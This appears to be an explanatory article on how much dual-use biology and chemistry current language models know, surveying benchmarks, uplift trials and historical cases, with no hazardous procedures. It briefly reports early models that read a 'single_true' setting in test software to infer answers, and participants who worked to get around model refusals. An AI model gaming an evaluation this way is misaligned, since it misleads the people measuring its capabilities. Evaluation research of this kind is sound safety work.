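# Dual-use biology and chemistry in language models: how much expertise raises concern

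## What is dual-use knowledge, and why does its depth in a language model matter?

Dual-use knowledge is knowledge with legitimate uses that could also help someone cause serious harm. Much of microbiology, virology and toxicology is dual-use. For example, a researcher developing a vaccine has to understand how a virus infects cells, and so would someone who wanted to use the virus as a weapon. The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) applies the term "dual-use" more broadly, to information, methods, products and technologies that come out of peaceful research and that someone could use to cause harm.

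Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pick up dual-use knowledge without anyone setting out to teach it. Their training text includes scientific papers, books and online discussions among biologists (Anthropic, *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, 2025). The depth of this knowledge matters. A model that can only paraphrase an encyclopaedia entry on a disease adds little to what a public library offers, but one that can work out why an experiment failed and suggest what to change gives help that people used to get from a trained colleague.

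Knowledge of how an ordinary door lock works is dual-use, because locksmiths and lock designers need it and a burglar could use it. Hardly anyone would want it kept out of libraries. But almost nobody except the caretaker has an honest use for the master-key pattern of a particular block of flats, which opens every door in the building. Hazardous knowledge in biology and chemistry is like that pattern. It is the small part of dual-use knowledge whose value to an attacker people judge to outweigh the benefit of open access.

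Harmful and beneficial uses of scientific knowledge are hard to separate. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of the company's models, points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. Scientists do not always see this overlap in their own work, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026). Official oversight rules define a narrower category, "dual-use research of concern", for the cases that need the most care.

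### Knowledge, capability, uplift and risk

Public discussion often conflates four claims that each need separate evidence: that a model knows a lot of biology, that it can apply that knowledge, that it helps people, and that it makes an attack more likely.

Knowledge is what a model can recall or explain, and benchmarks (fixed sets of questions) measure it. On one of them, the Virology Capabilities Test, the leading model in the original study answered 43.8% of specialised troubleshooting questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists working within their own areas. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports these figures and adds that such a score does not show that a model can carry out an experiment from start to finish. In a real project, someone has to work out which facts matter, which the writer of a test question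 has already done.

Capability is what a model can do with its knowledge, such as planning work, writing code, operating other software, and detecting its own mistakes. It can be lower or higher than a benchmark score suggests. It can be higher because software built around a model may let it use outside tools and act on the results. Chan and colleagues describe laboratory checks in which scripts from an OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, successfully directed a liquid-handling robot to assemble DNA, which a multiple-choice score could not have established.

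Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with a stated baseline, usually the internet alone. If 10 people in 100 complete a task with a search engine and 15 in 100 complete it with a model, the uplift is five percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. If 90 in 100 already succeed with the search engine, even an excellent model can add little. A capable model also doesn't help a user who asks the wrong question or cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Uplift also depends on the kind of task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found a large advantage for novices on tasks done at a computer, but a randomised trial with 153 participants, using models of about the same generation, found no significant improvement in novices' completion of laboratory tasks.

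Without a baseline, a demonstration of what a model can do can look like evidence of uplift. In an early classroom exercise, students without scientific training used chatbots for an hour to gather information about pandemic pathogens, and the results alarmed many people. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, notes that no comparison group searched the internet for the same information. Baselines also change. Web searches now often return AI-written summaries, so an "internet only" group may still be using a language model unless the experimenters prevent it.

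The WHO calls a dangerous object or piece of information a hazard, and defines risk by how likely the hazard is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be. For deliberate attacks, risk is roughly the product of three quantities: the number of people who try, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a success would do. Uplift mainly affects the chance of success. Doubling a tiny chance matters little if almost nobody tries, but it matters a good deal if many people do or if one success could start a pandemic.

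Few people seem to attempt biological attacks. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* observes that such attacks are extremely rare, even though the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year. Skill plainly does not create intent. But risk can also rise when a model doesn't make anyone more capable. Sandbrink suggests that if AI assistants make a laboratory feat look more achievable, more people may attempt it, and one of them may succeed.

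Direct evidence about this last step is almost impossible to get. Steph Guerra, who leads the think tank RAND's work on AI and biology, told The Irish Times that nobody can test biology end to end, because nobody can run a trial in which a person builds a bioweapon. Researchers therefore infer risk from partial evidence, and even the best of it is scarce. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on when models should refuse biological requests, describes studies of real people as expensive, slow and ethically constrained, and so treats tests of the model itself as a necessary complement. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said in the same Irish Times article that scientists do not agree on how much risk AI poses in biology.

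### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is what people have written down, such as facts, theories and published procedures. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice or from a mentor and find hard to put in writing. Anthropic's examples are the faint visual cues that experienced workers use to judge how a reaction is going, and the parts of a procedure that everyone in a laboratory knows but nobody has written down.

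Sandbrink distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. "Somatic" tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as the muscle memory for using a pipette, and text does little to teach it (laboratory robots might one day make it less necessary). "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments that a person could describe but that are rarely published. "Communal" tacit knowledge is spread across specialists in several fields, none of whom has all of it. Depth matters mainly because a model that has learned from papers and forum posts in many disciplines could plausibly supply some of the weak and communal kinds, filling in what a published account left out. A shallow model makes explicit knowledge easier to find, but that knowledge was mostly available before.

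Written tests can measure only the part of this knowledge that someone has put into words. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assesses "formal and tacit" knowledge together and acknowledges that its tests do not cover every ability that could matter in real use. Researchers disagree about how much of a barrier the knowledge that nobody has put into words presents to a determined beginner.

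### What an attacker needs, and who the attackers might be

Knowledge is only one of the things an attacker needs to cause mass harm. They must also want to do it, stay motivated through months of setbacks, obtain materials and equipment, and practise the procedures enough to succeed. The work takes time, during which suppliers, neighbours or the police may notice something. It also takes organisation, which secrecy makes harder. Sandbrink cites the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret as a limit on the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats biological harm as a process of several steps, with opportunities for policy to intervene along the way, and points out that pathogens and toxins can already cause harm without AI.

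Actors differ in what they lack. Chan and colleagues argue that studies should report uplift separately for each type of actor, and the table follows their distinctions.

| Actor | Starting position | What a model might change |
|---|---|---|
| Lone actor | Limited expertise, few means | Gives information and troubleshooting; physical work remains the obstacle |
| Organised group | Pooled skills and facilities | Helps turn information into practical capacity |
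| Insider | Legitimate access to a laboratory | Matters less than the access itself, which also weakens safeguards placed on the model |
| State programme | Specialists, private data, advanced facilities | Adds little in relative terms, though a small gain could have large effects |

Expertise can vary within each of these rows. A novice has little or no laboratory experience in the task, though studies draw the line in different places, and an expert has trained in the relevant field, usually to doctoral level. Chan and colleagues think that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than novices, even though novices have more to learn, because they can ask sharper questions and judge the answers. They think experts in the field would mostly gain speed and breadth. If they are right, a trial on complete beginners could miss the people a model helps most.

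### Aum Shinrikyo

The most extensive known non-state biological weapons programme was run by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members and two dozen properties in Japan, had offices in three other countries, and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological work had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult repeatedly tried to spread two biological agents but, as far as anyone can tell, harmed no one with them.

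The cult's chemical programme did kill people. On March 20, 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. Zanders (1999), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, counts thirteen dead and more than 5,500 injured, while Transformer puts the deaths at fourteen. Even this was a limited success by the cult's own standards, because its members never worked out how to release the sarin effectively. A more competent attack could have killed hundreds.

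Bleek concludes that the cult's biological effort failed for several reasons, and that if the cult had overcome one obstacle, the next would probably have stopped it. One reason was a lack of tacit knowledge. The virologist in charge was an expert by education but had no practical feel for working with bacteria, which made him close to a novice at this task. More worryingly, Sandbrink suggests that a chatbot might have corrected a basic misunderstanding the lead scientist had and helped him where he failed despite having written instructions. That seems plausible for some of the obstacles, but less so for the cult's short attention span and impatience with technical problems, which no answer from a chatbot would have cured.

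The Aum case is limited evidence either way. Bleek thinks Aum failed as much because of its own bungling as because the work was difficult, and a future group could be more competent. Most of what outsiders know about the programme comes from interviews with former members, some of them on death row. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) used these interviews in *Aum Shinrikyo*, the main study of the programme. Bleek had worked on the early stages of that research, so the two accounts are not independent.

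### Why biology gets more attention than chemistry

On this record, chemistry looks like the more immediate danger. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary and the Aum study's lead author, drew that conclusion in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He said that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, whereas a suitably trained person can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe. AI developers have nevertheless put most of their effort into biology.

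The main reason for concentrating on biology is that some biological agents spread by themselves. Harming more people with a chemical weapon takes more of the chemical, but a contagious virus copies itself and can travel far beyond the original target. Anthropic gives this as one of its two reasons for focusing on biology. The other is that materials are now less of an obstacle, because DNA synthesis has become cheaper and standard laboratory kits and equipment easier to buy.

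Controls on materials are also weaker for biology than for chemistry. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to declare activities involving listed chemicals and to admit inspectors, while the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. When Sandbrink wrote in 2023, companies that make DNA to order were screening orders voluntarily. The United States has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* report listed by Homeland Security Newswire.

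Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* that the whole field has focused on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglected chemical weapons, explosives, organised groups and states. Because the technical steps differ, they say, a test about viruses cannot replace a test about chemicals. They are surely right about testing. But their argument is largely about which outcomes are more probable, so it does not defeat the case for focusing on biology, which rests on how bad the worst outcome would be. Danzig's contrast between biology and chemistry gives them some further support. If chemistry depends less on hands-on skill, written knowledge matters more there, and the same depth of knowledge in a language model might take a user further.

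### Language models and biological design tools

Biological design tools, a term Sandbrink introduced in his article, also raise concern. These AI systems learn from biological data such as protein structures and DNA sequences, and they help scientists design new proteins or other biological agents. Sandbrink argues that language models mainly make existing knowledge accessible to more people, while design tools mainly extend what already skilled people can do, letting them make things that nature has not produced. He worries most about combining the two, which could give many more people those advanced capabilities.

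Design tools are hard to use. A journalist at the publication Transformer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and understood little of the entry. The tools are also harder to restrict than a company's chatbot. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which 61.5% of the tools that its analysts classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source, so chatbot safeguards don't apply to them. Researchers have used design tools to create complete, working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, but no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that then proved viable in the laboratory.

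The division between the two kinds of system is becoming less clear. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that he expects people to put biological questions to AI agents, which will run the specialised tools and explain the results in ordinary language. Some of this has already happened. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing a drug, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). A language model that can operate design tools competently can supply some of the expertise that people used to need to use them.

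## How much biology and chemistry do current models know?

The best current models answer written questions about biology better than most specialists, including questions about why an experiment went wrong. They are weaker at some tasks with many steps and at predicting the results of unpublished experiments. There is much less evidence on chemistry.

Benchmarks differ so much in difficulty that a score of 90% on one can be less impressive than 50% on another. The easiest only require a model to recognise a correct fact. Harder ones require it to find the mistake in a procedure or complete a computer task from beginning to end.

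### Facts and published procedures

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a multiple-choice test of the concepts behind hazardous work, including the development of biological weapons. OpenAI's December 2024 model o1 scored about 87% on it, compared with 60% for human experts, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by members of the team behind a later virology test. Because a model scored that high almost two years ago, WMDP is no longer very useful for comparing current models, and it covers only theory.

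LAB-Bench, a set of tests from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers everyday tasks in biology research, such as reading figures, searching the literature and handling DNA sequences. One part, ProtocolQA, tests knowledge of protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. The question writers put a serious error into each of a set of common published protocols and described the result of following the faulty version. Test-takers must say how to fix the protocol. On the multiple-choice version, OpenAI's o3 scored 78% in 2025, almost the same as the experts' average of 79%.

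OpenAI later made 108 of these questions harder by removing the answer options. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience tried them, and the 80th percentile score was 54%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 41.4%. Astra is much stronger than o3, so the change of format probably explains most of the drop from 78%. A model that sees the options only has to recognise the right fix, but a person with a failed experiment has no options to choose from.

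Two 2025 surveys, each testing many models on many benchmarks, found the leading models near or above expert level in areas such as molecular biology, genetics and cloning. Justen's *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* covered 27 models and eight benchmarks. Dev and colleagues at RAND published *Toward Comprehensive Benchmarking of the Biological Knowledge of Frontier Large Language Models* in November. Justen also found that scores on some older tests, including the biology part of WMDP, had levelled off well below 100%, which suggests that some questions or official answers are wrong.

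The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on private questions that are not multiple choice. It has more than 280 questions each in biology and chemistry, covering topics such as experiment design, laboratory techniques and the output of scientific software. In biology, people with doctorates or equivalent professional experience scored 38%. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes models that scored 40% below that baseline in 2022, passed it in early 2024, and scored 60% above it by 2025. Both differences are relative to the experts' score, so the best models scored roughly 61%.

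### The Virology Capabilities Test

Developers and researchers cite the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) more often than any other benchmark on this subject. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, built it with the Center for AI Safety. Fifty-seven virologists helped develop its 322 questions, many of which came from problems in their own experiments. Many questions include an image, and the writers aimed for questions that a quick search would not answer. The test covers practical methods with dual-use potential, but SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material.

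A virologist who specializes in one family of viruses may know little about the methods used on another. To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave each of the 36 virologists questions from their own sub-field and excluded any they had written or reviewed. The virologists could use the internet, and their average score was the 22.1% mentioned earlier.

That figure looks surprisingly low for specialists on their own ground, and the scoring explains much of it. Each question comes with between four and ten statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for selecting every true statement and no false one. Suppose a question describes a sponge cake that came out flat, and offers these statements:

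- The baking powder may have been too old.
- The cook may have opened the oven too early.
- More flour would have made the cake lighter.
- The cook may have stirred the air out of the batter.

The first, second and fourth statements are true. Someone who ticks only the first two gets no credit, even though both are right. On an ordinary question with four options and one correct answer, a blind guess succeeds 25% of the time. Here a guesser can tick or leave each of the four statements, so only one of 16 possible answers is correct and a guess succeeds about 6% of the time. With ten statements there are 1,024 possible answers, and a guess succeeds about 0.1% of the time.

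Partial knowledge also scores poorly under this rule. An expert who judges each of six statements correctly 78% of the time will get all six right only about 22% of the time (0.78 to the sixth power). Likewise, a score of 58% corresponds to judging about 91% of the statements correctly. This is a rough guide because questions vary in length and someone who misunderstands a question will probably get several of its statements wrong, but it suggests the virologists knew a good deal more than their 22% score implies. By this estimate, the best models still make fewer than half as many mistakes per statement as the virologists.

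The best-known result from the original study is that o3 "outperformed 94% of experts", meaning that it scored higher than 34 of the 36 virologists. Its own score was 43.8% of questions answered correctly. The 94% figure is imprecise because outscoring one more or one fewer virologist would change it by almost three percentage points. SecureBio also notes that experts often answer only a subset of the questions in its tests, so an individual's score can depend heavily on which questions they received.

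Newer models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and later GPT-5.5, have scored higher than every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The table combines older scores from TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development* page, which tracks this benchmark, with 2026 results from sources including SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1.

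| Test-taker | Year | VCT score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists, average | 2025 | 22.1% | OpenAI, from the original study |
| o1 | 2024 | 35% | TakeoverBench |
| o3 | 2025 | 44% | TakeoverBench |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 48% | TakeoverBench |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 52% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | about 54% | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2026 | 58% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 55.8% (OpenAI's run), 57.8% (SecureBio's run) | OpenAI |

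Small differences near the bottom of the table mean little. When Anthropic recently updated the software it uses to run VCT, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%. Anthropic does not regard the differences as meaningful.

Refusals make comparisons harder still, because evaluators count them in different ways. A model that answers 50 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 40 wrong and refuses 10 scores 50% if refusals count as failures. SecureBio leaves refused questions out, which gives 50 out of 90, or 56%. OpenAI also publishes a figure that counts every refusal as correct, which here would be 60%, and treats it as a cautious upper limit on what the model knows. For Astra on VCT, the upper limit is 63.1%.

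### Knowledge that is hard to look up

A model might do well on a test because its training text contained the answers. To guard against this, OpenAI built two tests from unpublished material. It wrote the first, a set of 60 multiple-choice questions, with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Some answers are known only to people who have tried the procedure, and a reader could find others only by tracking down the scientists who wrote a paper or knowing people in the field.

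Astra answered 38 of these questions correctly, declined to answer 16 fully for safety reasons, and got 6 wrong. This gives it a score of 63%, below the experts' 80%. Its score rises to 90% if the refusals count as correct and 86% if they are left out. The 63% reflects Astra's safety training more than gaps in its knowledge.

For the second test, TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 procedures they had used in their own laboratories. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps substantially. They then introduced realistic mistakes, such as poor technique in preparing a sample, and described the failed result. The test is not multiple choice. Twelve other scientists with doctorates took it, and OpenAI used their 80th percentile score, 36.4%, as its baseline. Astra scored 48.4%.

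Astra scored above the expert baseline on TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished procedures, but below it on ProtocolQA, which uses well-known ones. If models did well only by remembering published text, we would expect the opposite. The comparison is rough because the two baselines came from small, different groups of scientists, but memorisation is still a poor explanation for the TroubleshootingBench score.

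SecureBio's World-Class Bio is more specialized, with 96 questions that require knowledge only a handful of people in the world have. Test-takers write out their answers, and evaluators mark each one against a list of things it must and must not contain. Newer models do not always do better in every area of biology. Astra came out a few months after GPT-5.6 Sol and did better on VCT, but it scored 61.6% on World-Class Bio, compared with 67.6% for Sol in the same set of results.

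### Tasks with several steps

Unlike answering a single question, research requires a series of decisions, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Evaluators test whether models can handle this by running them as agents, with software that lets them search, write code and use other programs. AISI tested agents on designing plasmids, small circles of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. By 2025 agents could work out which sequences a design needed and fetch them from online databases, even when given very general instructions, but they often failed to join the sequences in the right order.

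SecureBio's ABC-Bench tests a few of the separate computer tasks involved in assembling viral DNA. The comparison group was biologists with doctorates, at least a year of molecular biology and two years of coding. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, the leading models matched or beat these biologists on well-documented technical procedures, but results were mixed on tasks that needed some creativity. When SecureBio gave the same tasks to GPT-5.5, the reviewers found its biological reasoning strong, but it sometimes submitted code with the wrong indentation, an error that a human programmer would fix in seconds but that can cause an agent to fail the task.

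Current models can also do much of the work in longer projects. In a SecureBio test called ReproBAIT, an agent reads a paper describing an AI tool for biology and has to rebuild the tool independently. A version of Astra without refusal training recovered 83% of the published tools' performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks. An earlier SecureBio report gave Sol an average of 82%. The two Sol figures presumably differ because the tasks or settings were different, and an average over a few large tasks can change considerably. Anthropic uses two long planning tasks in virology and treats any score above 0.80 as notable. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on them.

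Current models are most clearly weak on questions whose answers nobody has published. One of OpenAI's new tests uses unpublished laboratory measurements of how 411 single changes to a well-studied human protein affect its function. The model is given the results for about half of the changes and has to predict the rest. OpenAI scores the predictions with R², which equals 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Astra scored 0.40, below OpenAI's provisional threshold for concern of 0.60. It also fell below the thresholds on OpenAI's three other current tests of biological prediction, which deal with viruses and the cells they infect or with the protein shells of viruses. OpenAI admits that the thresholds are hard to set, and it settled three of the four partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

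### Chemistry

Most of what we know about models' chemistry knowledge comes from AISI's private questions, on which human specialists scored 48%. By late 2025 models had passed that baseline too. Their chemistry scores had lagged behind their biology scores, though AISI described chemistry as catching up quickly. The scores are good evidence of general knowledge, but they don't show how well a model would help someone whose reaction keeps failing, because the questions cover general chemistry, experimental design and software as well as technique.

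OpenAI's FrontierScience tests expert-level science in two parts, one in the style of an international olympiad and one closer to real research. GPT-5.2, the best model when OpenAI introduced the test, scored 77% on the first part and 25% on the second. These scores are hard to interpret because they combine physics, chemistry and biology, and a model could be good at one subject and poor at another.

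Developers' safety tests add little information about chemistry. OpenAI has one category for biological and chemical risk, but it concentrates on biology and uses those results to judge both. Anthropic's automated tests in this area cover only biology. To assess chemistry, it has specialists work with the model and rate its help from 0 (no more useful than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (like a world-leading expert). Two chemists rated Claude Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Three ratings are too few to show whether the third chemist had a harder problem, asked worse questions or was stricter.

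Hersman and Nelson object to using biology tests in place of chemistry tests, and their objection applies to OpenAI's approach. A model can be accurate about how cells behave but poor at planning a chemical reaction, or the reverse.

### Why a high score can mislead

Many of these benchmarks are becoming saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) at RAND studied this in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It uses the pattern of right and wrong answers across many models to estimate how hard each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. They found that many of the tasks no longer provide useful information. Recent progress has come mainly on the difficult tasks, which researchers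 also think matter most for real-world risk, so a model's average over all questions can hide the change of most interest. SecureBio now publishes its scores on a dashboard, partly to notice when a test stops being useful. OpenAI is considering dropping both of its tests built from unpublished material because it thinks they are at or near saturation.

A score can also be too high because information has leaked. Evaluators call a test contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training text. Keeping the questions private helps, but clues can still leak in other ways. In one of OpenAI's older tests, a model had to work out which of five candidate proteins would attach to a target. OpenAI didn't tell the models how many answers were correct, but some early versions of its models found out from a setting in the test software whose name contained "single_true".

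The scoring can also be flawed. OpenAI has retired a test of DNA design because it relied on another AI system, rather than a laboratory, to judge the designs. A model could have raised its score by copying that system's mistakes. Anthropic plans to drop a different DNA-design test, whose automatic scoring can reject workable designs and accept ones that would not work.

The human scores behind phrases like "expert level" also have limits. Twelve people took TroubleshootingBench, so its 80th-percentile mark depends on two or three of them. Developers also choose different comparisons. On VCT, Anthropic uses the experts' average of 22.1%, while OpenAI uses an estimated 80th percentile of 31%. Experts take these tests alone, in limited time, on problems somebody else chose. In their own laboratories they can ask a colleague, repeat a step or come back to the problem the next day, and nobody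 has measured how well they would do on the same questions under those conditions. Outscoring specialists on these tests is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds that a model could replace them.

Finally, experts who write benchmark questions pick out the details that matter, which real users have to do for themselves. Anthropic asked some of its scientifically trained fellows to attempt a design task with Claude Mythos 5.1, and they found they needed their expertise just to phrase requests that drew out useful information. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study scored lower with a model's help than the models did alone. Users also have to judge the replies. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes gave quantities that were guesses or were wrong by a factor of ten, and that the people who caught these errors knew enough to challenge it.

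Contributors to AI Frontiers took a more confident view in 2025 than VCT supports. They accepted that WMDP left room for doubt about practical usefulness, but thought that VCT appeared to settle the question because it focuses on laboratory problems. VCT shows that a model can pick out the true statements about a failed experiment once an expert has described it, which is a rarer and more useful ability than reciting facts. It does not show that a beginner would notice the failure, describe it properly and carry out the fix. Most of Turner's long review, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), is about the gap between what such tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk.

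## Do models help people on planning and problem-solving tasks?

Novices do much better on hard written biology questions when they have language models as well as the internet. The best evidence is a 2026 study of 57 novices. Two earlier studies, which used models from 2023, found no significant gain.

### The early studies

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes the classroom exercise mentioned earlier, which took place at MIT and had no internet-only comparison group.

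*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, compared planning with and without a language model. Researchers played attackers in four fictional scenarios. Twelve teams of three had seven weeks to write a plan, with at most 80 hours of work per person. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others each had the internet and a language model. RAND did not name the two models, which dated from the summer of 2023.

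Experts in biology and security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND combined the biological and operational scores using a geometric mean, the square root of their product, so that a team could not fully make up for bad biology with good logistics. One team that scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations received a combined score of 2.37, compared with 2.88 under an ordinary average.

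Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. None of the plans came close to being good enough to carry out. With only 12 teams, however, the study would probably have missed a moderate benefit. The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly one point either way, so the models could have lowered scores by as much as 1.2 points or raised them by as much as 0.8.

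Refusals also affected the result. One model declined so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. The other refused less often, but its users had to check its answers, and one team thought it might have slowed them down. RAND later added a team skilled at getting around refusals, and that team got the highest score, 5.24. The score may not mean that refusals had kept the other teams from getting real help. Mouton and colleagues attributed it mainly to the team's careful reading of published research. Also, only four experts scored the team's plan, and they skipped the joint discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

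OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial of individuals. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone had internet access, and OpenAI also gave GPT-4 to a random half of each group. Each participant completed five written research tasks, which took about 20 to 30 minutes each. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

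The experts' and students' gains are not comparable, because the experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered hazardous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version. By one automated count, about 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal or a technical error, compared with 1% of the experts'. OpenAI also noticed that students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around the safeguards.

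Critics also questioned the phrase "not significant". OpenAI compared many outcomes, which makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. To allow for this, OpenAI used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so with ten comparisons the threshold for each would be 0.5%. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports the objection that this correction was inappropriate. OpenAI acknowledges that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else, and that missing a real danger may be worse than raising a false alarm. The trial is probably best read as weak evidence that GPT-4 helped a little, at least when it did not refuse.

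*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the existing research and described it as at an early stage and often speculative or limited in its methods. Views at RAND have also changed. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They relied on examples, which don't show how far the same users would get with a search engine.

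### A larger study of novices

Researchers at SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, published *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* in February 2026. The study gave 57 novices access to several models, whereas some earlier novice trials had only eight to ten participants and Anthropic's trials tested one model at a time. All the participants reported having little or no experience of complex biological experiments.

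Ten participants, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology and film, answered written questions over two months. They alternated between using models and using the internet alone, so the researchers could compare each person's work under both conditions. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. They worked on longer computer tasks, with or without models, and usually did only one each.

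The eight task sets included VCT, LAB-Bench, World-Class Bio and ABC-Bench. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a single VCT question to 13 hours for a long planning task in virology. Participants with models could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others, including Claude Opus 4 after Anthropic released it halfway through the study. The researchers told the internet-only participants to turn off AI features in their web searches, so this group was a baseline without AI only if participants complied.

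Novices with models did better on seven of the eight task sets. The table gives average scores, out of 1, for four of the tasks.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 4.0 |
| One of three ABC-Bench tasks | 0.167 | 0.778 | 4.7 |
| Long-form virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | 0.9 |

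The gains were not universal even within a task set. On another of the ABC-Bench tasks, neither group scored anything.

### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

Zhang and colleagues report an odds ratio of 4.16 for accuracy, comparing novices with models to novices without them. In their summary, they write that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but accuracy itself rose by a smaller factor.

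The odds of getting a question right are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. After adjusting for variability, the researchers estimate that models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Because of the adjustment, these figures don't match the raw scores in the table. Accuracy of 5% gives odds of 5/95, or 0.053, and accuracy of 17% gives odds of 17/83, or 0.205. The odds ratio is therefore 0.205/0.053, or 3.9, and the published 4.16 presumably comes from the same calculation without rounding. The ratio of the accuracies is 17/5, or 3.4.

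In this case the odds ratio and the ratio of accuracies are fairly close because both accuracies are low, but the difference grows as accuracy rises. Suppose a model raises a group's accuracy from 50% to 80%. The odds of a correct answer rise from 1 to 4, so the odds ratio is 4, although the group is only 1.6 times as accurate. Treating the odds ratio as a ratio of accuracies would give the group an impossible accuracy of 200%.

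The researchers' 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87. If accuracy without models is 5%, this corresponds to an accuracy with models of about 12% to 27%. The models almost certainly helped, but how much is very uncertain. At 17% accuracy, people still get about five questions in six wrong, although the all-or-nothing scoring on several of the tests makes this sound worse than it is.

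### Novices against experts

Four of the task sets had scores from experts who had used the internet but no language model. Novices with models outscored the experts on three of them. The novices scored 0.277 against the experts' 0.222 on VCT, and 0.413 against 0.310 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which asks practical questions about lab work with pathogens. The experts scored higher on a test of molecular biology, with 0.325 against 0.253.

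The novices could spend up to 90 minutes on a question, while the experts had 15 to 30. Time alone does not explain the result, since novices with 90 minutes and only the internet scored 0.051 on VCT, less than a quarter of the experts' score. But nobody knows how the experts would have scored with 90 minutes or with the same models. The comparison shows that novices with a model and more time can match the written answers of experts without a model.

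### Models alone against novices with models

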